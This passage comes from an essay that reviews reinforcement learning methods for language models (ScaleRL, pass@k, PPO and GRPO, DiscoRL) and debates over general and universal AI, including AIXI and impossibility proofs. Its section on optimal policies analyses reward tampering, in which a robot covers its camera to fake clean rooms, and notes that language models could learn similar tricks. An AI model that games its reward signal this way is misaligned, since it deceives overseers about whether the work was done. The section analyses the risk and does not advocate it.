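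Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants had similar ceilings. Going back to DAPO or to less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, though DAPO was slower. A choice that seems essential in one recipe may therefore hardly matter in another. Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping ScaleRL's choices, because more precise arithmetic helped a larger model.

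The fitted curves predicted later results well. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched performance up to 100,000. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with more, so short experiments can lead researchers to choose the wrong algorithm.

ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the established recipes in the comparison. Every problem has a correct answer, so a perfect policy would score 1, but a network of this size may not be able to represent one. A larger model, trained with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, did better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Performance here therefore depends on the starting model as well as the algorithm.

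### New abilities or better odds?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds in a single attempt, while pass@256 measures how much it can solve when given 256 attempts.

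The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems that the base models had solved, at least one answer used sound reasoning.

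Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Training raises average pass@1 from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, whereas the trained model solves only the first.

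Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, in the same software. They measured how far each trained model's success rate in one attempt (pass@1) fell short of the base model's success rate within 256 attempts (pass@256). The gaps ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

This fits the policy gradient formula, since training can reinforce only answers that the model has already produced. But training may still teach the model to solve problems that it almost never solved before. Suppose a solution needs five steps, each of which the base model gets right 1% of the time. It will get all five right about once in ten billion attempts. If the model can practise each step on easier problems until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will get all five right in about 59% of attempts. Pass@k also has no natural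 limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer if k were astronomically large.

Others have reached the opposite conclusion. Khatri and colleagues describe an experiment called ProRL, in which a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained for about 2,000 steps on varied reasoning tasks, reportedly developed solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a base model's reasoning capacity, in this case by ordering the training material as a curriculum. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as possible improvements. Their evidence is strong for the training methods they tested, but it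 doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### PPO, GRPO and their successors

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (the number of attempts or answers used for each update) and how much PPO relied on its critic. The tasks included swinging up a pendulum, controlling a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, solving mathematics problems and completing tasks in a computer terminal.

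A critic reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but can also bias it, because the critic's predictions are imperfect. Larger batches average out noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues measure how closely an estimate points in the true direction by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of size B, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B),

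where c is the cosine the method would reach with an unlimited batch and ν measures its noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 100, PPO's expected cosine is about 0.42 and GRPO's is 0.27. With a batch of 10,000, they are 0.60 and 0.86. The two methods are equal at a batch size of 620.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. The table gives the batch sizes at which GRPO overtook PPO, or at which PPO lost its lead and neither was clearly better.

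| Task | PPO relies heavily on critic | PPO relies moderately on critic | PPO relies lightly on critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO's lead gone from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
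| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | PPO's lead gone from 1,024 | PPO's lead gone from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer or more complex. Training a critic also takes extra computation, which was worthwhile mainly at small budgets. Wei and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. Their results for the terminal tasks are less certain because they trained each variant only once.

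This may explain why smaller comparisons disagree. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) changed only the algorithm and found that PPO did better on questions that need one search and GRPO on questions that need several. Training often collapsed with GRPO, but not with PPO or REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. In *AgentArk* (2026), the differences between PPO and GRPO were all under one percentage point.

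*TIER* (2026) trained a model to use software tools with GRPO, DAPO and a third variant, and all three eventually reached high rewards. It concludes that performance depends on the design of the reward rather than on the algorithm. However, all three algorithms were given the same reward, so the experiment shows only that these related algorithms could learn from it.

New algorithms usually do well in their inventors' tests. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports 61.7% accuracy for its method and 56.2% for GRPO, and the worst of its five runs beat the best of GRPO's. But each update used only 16 answers, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such small batches put GRPO at a disadvantage. *ReSPO* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO and two of GRPO's successors. At one setting, the new method's average test score was within half a point of the best rival's. Its largest leads,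 of 3 to 6 points, were on difficult competition problems with a larger model.

The amount of training can also distort comparisons. In *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), GRPO found shorter delivery routes than REINFORCE but made about eight times as many updates. The number of updates can't fully explain the results, because PPO made about as many as GRPO and did worse than REINFORCE on some problems. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) compared PPO with two newer methods on simulated robots and found that their ranking changed from task to task. The differences between methods were often no larger than those between repeated runs of the same method.

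### Learning rules found by machine

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in Nature, describes a learning rule that a computer discovered. The system, DiscoRL, replaces the usual hand-written update formula with a neural network. This network receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Its parameters start out random, so its first updates are useless.

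Oh and colleagues improved the rule by using it to train many agents at once, each in its own environment. They measured how well the agents performed and calculated how to change the rule so that agents would learn better. Repeating this gradually produced an effective rule. It also gave meaning to some of the agents' predictions, which came to anticipate events such as large rewards. The finished rule can train new agents from scratch.

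The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without further changes on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they increased the number and variety of training environments.

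*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) had earlier reported a rule that was discovered using only toy environments and achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. DiscoRL is much stronger evidence that a learning rule can work in environments whose observations and actions are very different from those it was discovered with. But its tests were all games or game-like simulations, which share many features. The training environments give the rule an inductive bias, and it may do worse where that bias doesn't fit. DiscoRL is also a computable learner, so it can't be universal.

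People have also designed broadly useful algorithms by hand. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* presents Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks. According to its developers, it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. They compared it with PPO and chose the PPO implementation carefully, because public implementations differ substantially in performance.

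*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), an independent study, tested Disco103 on tasks where agents have to work with changing partners. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and its results depended on how the partners were changed. Tuning learning rates and other settings barely changed Disco103's performance, so the study attributes this sensitivity to the rule itself.

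Gaspard (2026) asks in *GREMLIN* whether the discovery process needs games designed by people. He used DiscoRL's method to train a rule on sixteen environments made from neural networks with random parameters. It is still unclear whether longer training on such environments could produce a competitive rule.

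## What do the limits imply for claims of general or universal AI?

Algorithms such as Dreamer and DiscoRL do well in many environments without being universal. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether such breadth should be called "general intelligence". LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

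### Is anyone general?

LeCun thinks that people seem general only to themselves. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we can't imagine. He says people play chess badly, for example, because they can't explore and remember enough possible continuations. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which he takes to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

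A counting argument supports him up to a point. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, different images made of 300 black or white pixels. A rule for sorting them into two groups can put each image in either group, and most rules can't be described much more briefly than by listing every image's group. That list takes one bit per image, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no brain could learn most of these rules.

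But no machine could learn these patternless rules either, and nobody would want to, so the argument doesn't show that people are narrow compared with anything that could exist. The number of learnable tasks is "small" only as a share of all possible tasks, and a tiny share of such a huge number can still include everything people have ever wanted to do.

The chess example shows that people aren't optimal. Hassabis accepts this even of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess, but the gadget can't learn to do anything else. Hassabis is more impressed that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

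Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and objects mainly to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and that can also fill gaps in human skills.

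The Decoder reports that the paper sorts definitions of general intelligence by whether they stress learning or performance and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. It also reports that the researchers consider Hassabis's definition either impossible to measure or inconsistent. Still, a machine that could learn to beat people at anything important would have most of what Hassabis seems to mean by "general", and neither side's position rules out such a machine.

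### Running any program and finding the right one

Hassabis also made a claim that is harder to defend. He wrote that a general architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", because brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program.

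A computer that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. A new laptop could run the best chess program ever written, but it won't play chess until someone installs a chess program. A universal computer can "learn" anything computable if a teacher supplies the program, much as children learn long division, but the information then comes from the teacher.

Learning from experience alone is different, because for every computable learner, Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence that the learner never learns to predict. Extra time and memory don't help, because the argument holds even if the learner uses any finite amount of both before each prediction. More data doesn't help either, because the sequence is endless and already supplies unlimited data. And if an agent's first action can lead to hell, the data it needs may arrive too late to help. So if Hassabis meant that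 one learner could learn everything computable from experience, he was wrong.

If Hassabis meant only that a learner can master any pattern whose source does much less computing than the learner, Legg's result for time-limited sequences supports him, at least for prediction.

He doesn't seem to rely on the theoretical claim when he makes forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January he gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and named several gaps in current systems' abilities, including in how they learn. He considers current models to be approximate Turing machines already, so by his own account being one can't be enough for AGI.

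LeCun draws a similar lesson from the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. As he describes it, they thought a program could solve any problem by searching for a solution, provided it could check whether a proposed solution was good. This is close to the argument that the right policy optimisation algorithm solves everything. According to LeCun, Newell and Simon didn't realise that the search usually takes too long. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare, and adding a 21st city multiplies this number by 20.

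LeCun correctly concludes that no system can solve every problem. But in the travelling salesman problem, a route slightly longer than the shortest is much easier to find than the shortest itself, and most people who plan routes would accept one.

### AIXI as an upper bound

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed recent attempt to connect AI forecasts with the theory of universal agents. It places machine intelligence on a continuous scale with AIXI at the top. An AGI on this scale is roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

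The scale is based on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's weighted average reward over all computable environments. AIXI has the highest possible average by definition, but Genewein and colleagues note that it doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment. A specialised system, such as a large language model, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to outperform such a system only if the set of tests is broad enough and AIXI has received the same training data.

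The measure is uncomputable, like AIXI, but a computable agent can still score close to the upper bound. At a discount factor of 0.99, as in the exhaustive search, everything after the first 459 days changes the value by less than 0.01. With finitely many actions and percepts, AIXI's choices over those days form a finite table, so some program contains that table and scores within 0.01 of AIXI. But nobody knows how to find this program, and its table would be far too large to store.

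The program also has an adversarial environment in which it gets no reward, but this barely affects its average. If the program is 1,000 bits long and its adversarial environment takes 1,020 bits to describe, that environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. An agent can therefore come close to the highest possible average and still fail completely in some environments.

Genewein and colleagues say that algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. They admit that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. They write that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress comes from searching more efficiently, with better inductive biases, heuristics and learned estimates of which options are promising.

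They also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Some are physical, such as the speed of light and the time experiments take. Others come from incomplete observations, computational complexity and the halting problem. But they acknowledge that these limits hardly help to predict whether an ASI could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. This seems right, since nobody has shown that curing ageing requires solving the halting problem, and limits on computational complexity often concern the worst case. Approximate solutions often work well with far less computing.

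The upper bound is also of little use for comparing real systems, because on a suitable universal computer even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then largely determine the inductive bias.

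### Can an uncomputable ideal guide research?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction. They think this somewhat supports the idea that current methods could reach ASI, though they call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

Sterkenburg doubts that this means much, since any computable predictor counts as such an approximation on some universal computer. It is enough for the computer to run only the chosen predictor until a time limit has passed. Even a program that always predicts 0 would count, so calling a language model an approximation tells us nothing about its quality.

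We could fix the universal computer in advance, for example by choosing a common programming language. Approximations would then differ in quality, but we would need a reason to prefer that language. Sterkenburg thinks such a reason would look very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

He also describes Sven Neth's dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. If the data come from a computable source, exact versions of the method based on different universal computers will almost certainly agree in the long run, which suggests that the choice of computer doesn't matter much. Since nobody can run the exact versions, defenders recommend computable approximations. But two approximations may never agree. Defenders therefore can't both use approximations to answer the worry about uncomputability and use eventual agreement to answer the worry about the choice of computer.

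One of Sterkenburg's examples is an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who set a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which functions it computed. Functions that a standard method could compress came up much more often than others. Mingard and colleagues saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction, which also favours simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little. Every predictor favours data that are short in some code, so a "simplicity bias" is definite only once we specify the code. He would rather ask which kinds of data suit the network's particular bias.

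His criticism counts against using AIXI to decide what to build next, because the theory's distinctive guarantee applies only to agents that nobody can run. The criticism doesn't affect the mathematical claim that AIXI has the highest average.

### Attempts to prove that human-level AI is impossible

Some researchers have used limits on computation to argue that even human-level AI is out of reach. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out and disputes their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

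Van Rooij and colleagues define a task called AI-by-Learning. The learner receives examples drawn from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It has to find a program A, no longer than some given length, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε.

B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of suitable ones in situation s. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The learner can also fail in most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. These standards are very low, so it would be striking if no efficient learner could meet them.

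In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that an efficient learner exists and use it to solve a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, strings of bits each have a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program always predicts the label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. We could give the examples to the learner and test the program it returned. If that program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. But Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable, so they conclude that no such learner exists.

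Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour is highly structured, since chess players follow the rules of chess and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learner could predict people very well and still be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't rule out such a learner.

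He supports this with an example about image recognition. If we replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection, the mathematics stays the same. The argument would then prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even prove that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy.

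One way to repair the proof would be to show that some human behaviour is impossible for any efficient learner to predict. People can carry out algorithms, including some that encrypt messages, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can carry out arbitrary ones in their heads. If they use pen and paper, examples that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is missing from the data, but failing at this wouldn't make a machine less human-like. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and rule out learners whose inductive biases happen to suit human behaviour.

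Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real task is at least as hard as their idealised one. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. His criticism is convincing, but he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Learning human behaviour may still be intractable for reasons nobody has identified.

The proof does show that no efficient learner succeeds on every distribution D that a fast program can sample from. So if Hassabis's "anything computable" is read as a promise of efficient learning, it fails, even if it is limited to very simple programs.

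### People are subject to the same limits

People who argue from these theorems often overlook that the limits apply to humans too. If a program with a source of random bits could simulate a person, that person's behaviour would be a computable policy, and some computable environment would forever keep them well below the best possible reward. The other limits don't require this assumption. Nobody can guarantee more than an even chance of reaching heaven in worlds A and B, or beat blind search on average over all functions. Since people aren't universal either, the fact that no machine is universal doesn't show that machines will never match people.

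One reply is that human thought isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. Even if he is right, that wouldn't mean people can do useful tasks that machines can't. AIXI is also uncomputable, and it still fails in some environments.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give a different argument that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject the reply that a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical process, and they deny that machines will ever have the models they need to act intelligently in open-ended environments.

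But a machine doesn't need to simulate a person to match one. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without modelling the grandmaster's brain. People also cope with open-ended environments that they can't model accurately. To rule out human-level machines, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify an ability that people have in such environments and machines lack. The theorems about universal learners don't identify such an ability, because they apply to people as well as machines.

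### What benchmark scores can show

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that prominent benchmarks are unreliable because models have seen the test questions during training, the tests contain errors, or developers have optimised for them. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they don't show that the underlying abilities are impossible.

High benchmark scores can't refute the impossibility theorems. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of 1,000 programs ever halts. One list of 1,000 answers is correct, and a program that prints this list scores 100%. The halting problem remains undecidable, because it concerns all programs rather than any finite set. A low score wouldn't confirm the theorem, since a better system might get every question right.

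The same is true of more impressive achievements. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and one that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results are evidence that current systems are competent at a wide range of difficult tasks, and they would be surprising if LeCun's "small number of tasks" were small in any practical sense. But they don't show how well the same systems would do in an environment designed to defeat them.

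### Is a trained system an optimal policy?

Some arguments in AI safety also depend on what optimal policies do. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a point for each room that looks clean to a camera. It can earn 20 points a day by cleaning, but 100 by covering the camera with a picture of a clean room. The optimal policy is to cover the camera. According to a familiar argument, a sufficiently well-trained robot would therefore cover it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a similar argument about learning agents that take control of their own reward signals.

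Other researchers object that this confuses the result of an optimisation process with the optimum. Training favours policies that earn more reward than the alternatives it has tried, but the final policy may not earn the most reward possible. The robot also may not choose its actions by working out which of them will bring the most reward, since the same training could have produced a robot with a fixed habit of cleaning.

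The objection is strong for policy gradient methods. If the untrained robot covers the camera in one run in a billion, it has only about a 0.1% chance of doing so even once during a million training runs. Meanwhile, every successful run of ordinary cleaning makes cleaning more likely, so the robot may never discover the trick.

Other algorithms may find the trick more easily. A robot that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it could work out what a covered camera would show before touching one. So could a language model that has read about similar tricks, if its training encourages it to make plans that earn reward. The objection therefore can't show that trained systems are safe, only that we need to know something about a system's training before we can predict what it will do.

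We can still learn something from optimal policies if we look at how much value a behaviour adds. Suppose a robot can earn at most 20 points a day if it leaves the camera alone, and at most 100 if it interferes with it. A robot that averages 90 must interfere with the camera on at least seven days out of eight. If interfering raised the maximum only to 20.5, a robot could come within one point of the optimum without ever touching the camera. We can reliably infer that a trained system shares a feature of the optimal policy only when every policy that earns as much reward as the system has that feature.

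Proofs that an optimal policy is safe have the opposite weakness, because they may not apply to a trained policy that is only close to optimal. For example, an optimal robot might never fall down the stairs, while a trained one has a 0.1% chance of falling on its first day. If a fall ends all reward, this risk lowers the robot's value by only about 0.1%. A policy can therefore lose little expected reward and still risk a disaster, especially if the reward doesn't count harm to a person at the bottom of the stairs.

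### From optimal to competent

Claims that general AI is coming seldom require it to be optimal. Genewein and colleagues' artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the machine that Goldfeder and colleagues propose only have to outperform people. To be competent in this sense, an agent must earn at least a certain reward in each of a stated set of environments.

Accepting less than optimal performance hardly helps if the set contains every computable environment. The best guarantee shrinks as the number of actions grows, in adversarial environments and in the choice between heaven and hell. With a thousand actions, the guarantee is about one in a thousand, so no computable agent can guarantee even modest competence in every environment.

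Lowering the standard removes the problem of ties between actions and makes many searches much shorter, including for the travelling salesman problem. If the set of environments contains only ones like those in which people live and work, none of the theorems rules out an agent that is competent in all of them.

People are evidence that a physical system can be this competent. But they start with what evolution has given them, spend years learning, and have teachers who supply much of what they know. Their existence doesn't show that a particular algorithm would find an equally good policy with an affordable amount of data and computing power.
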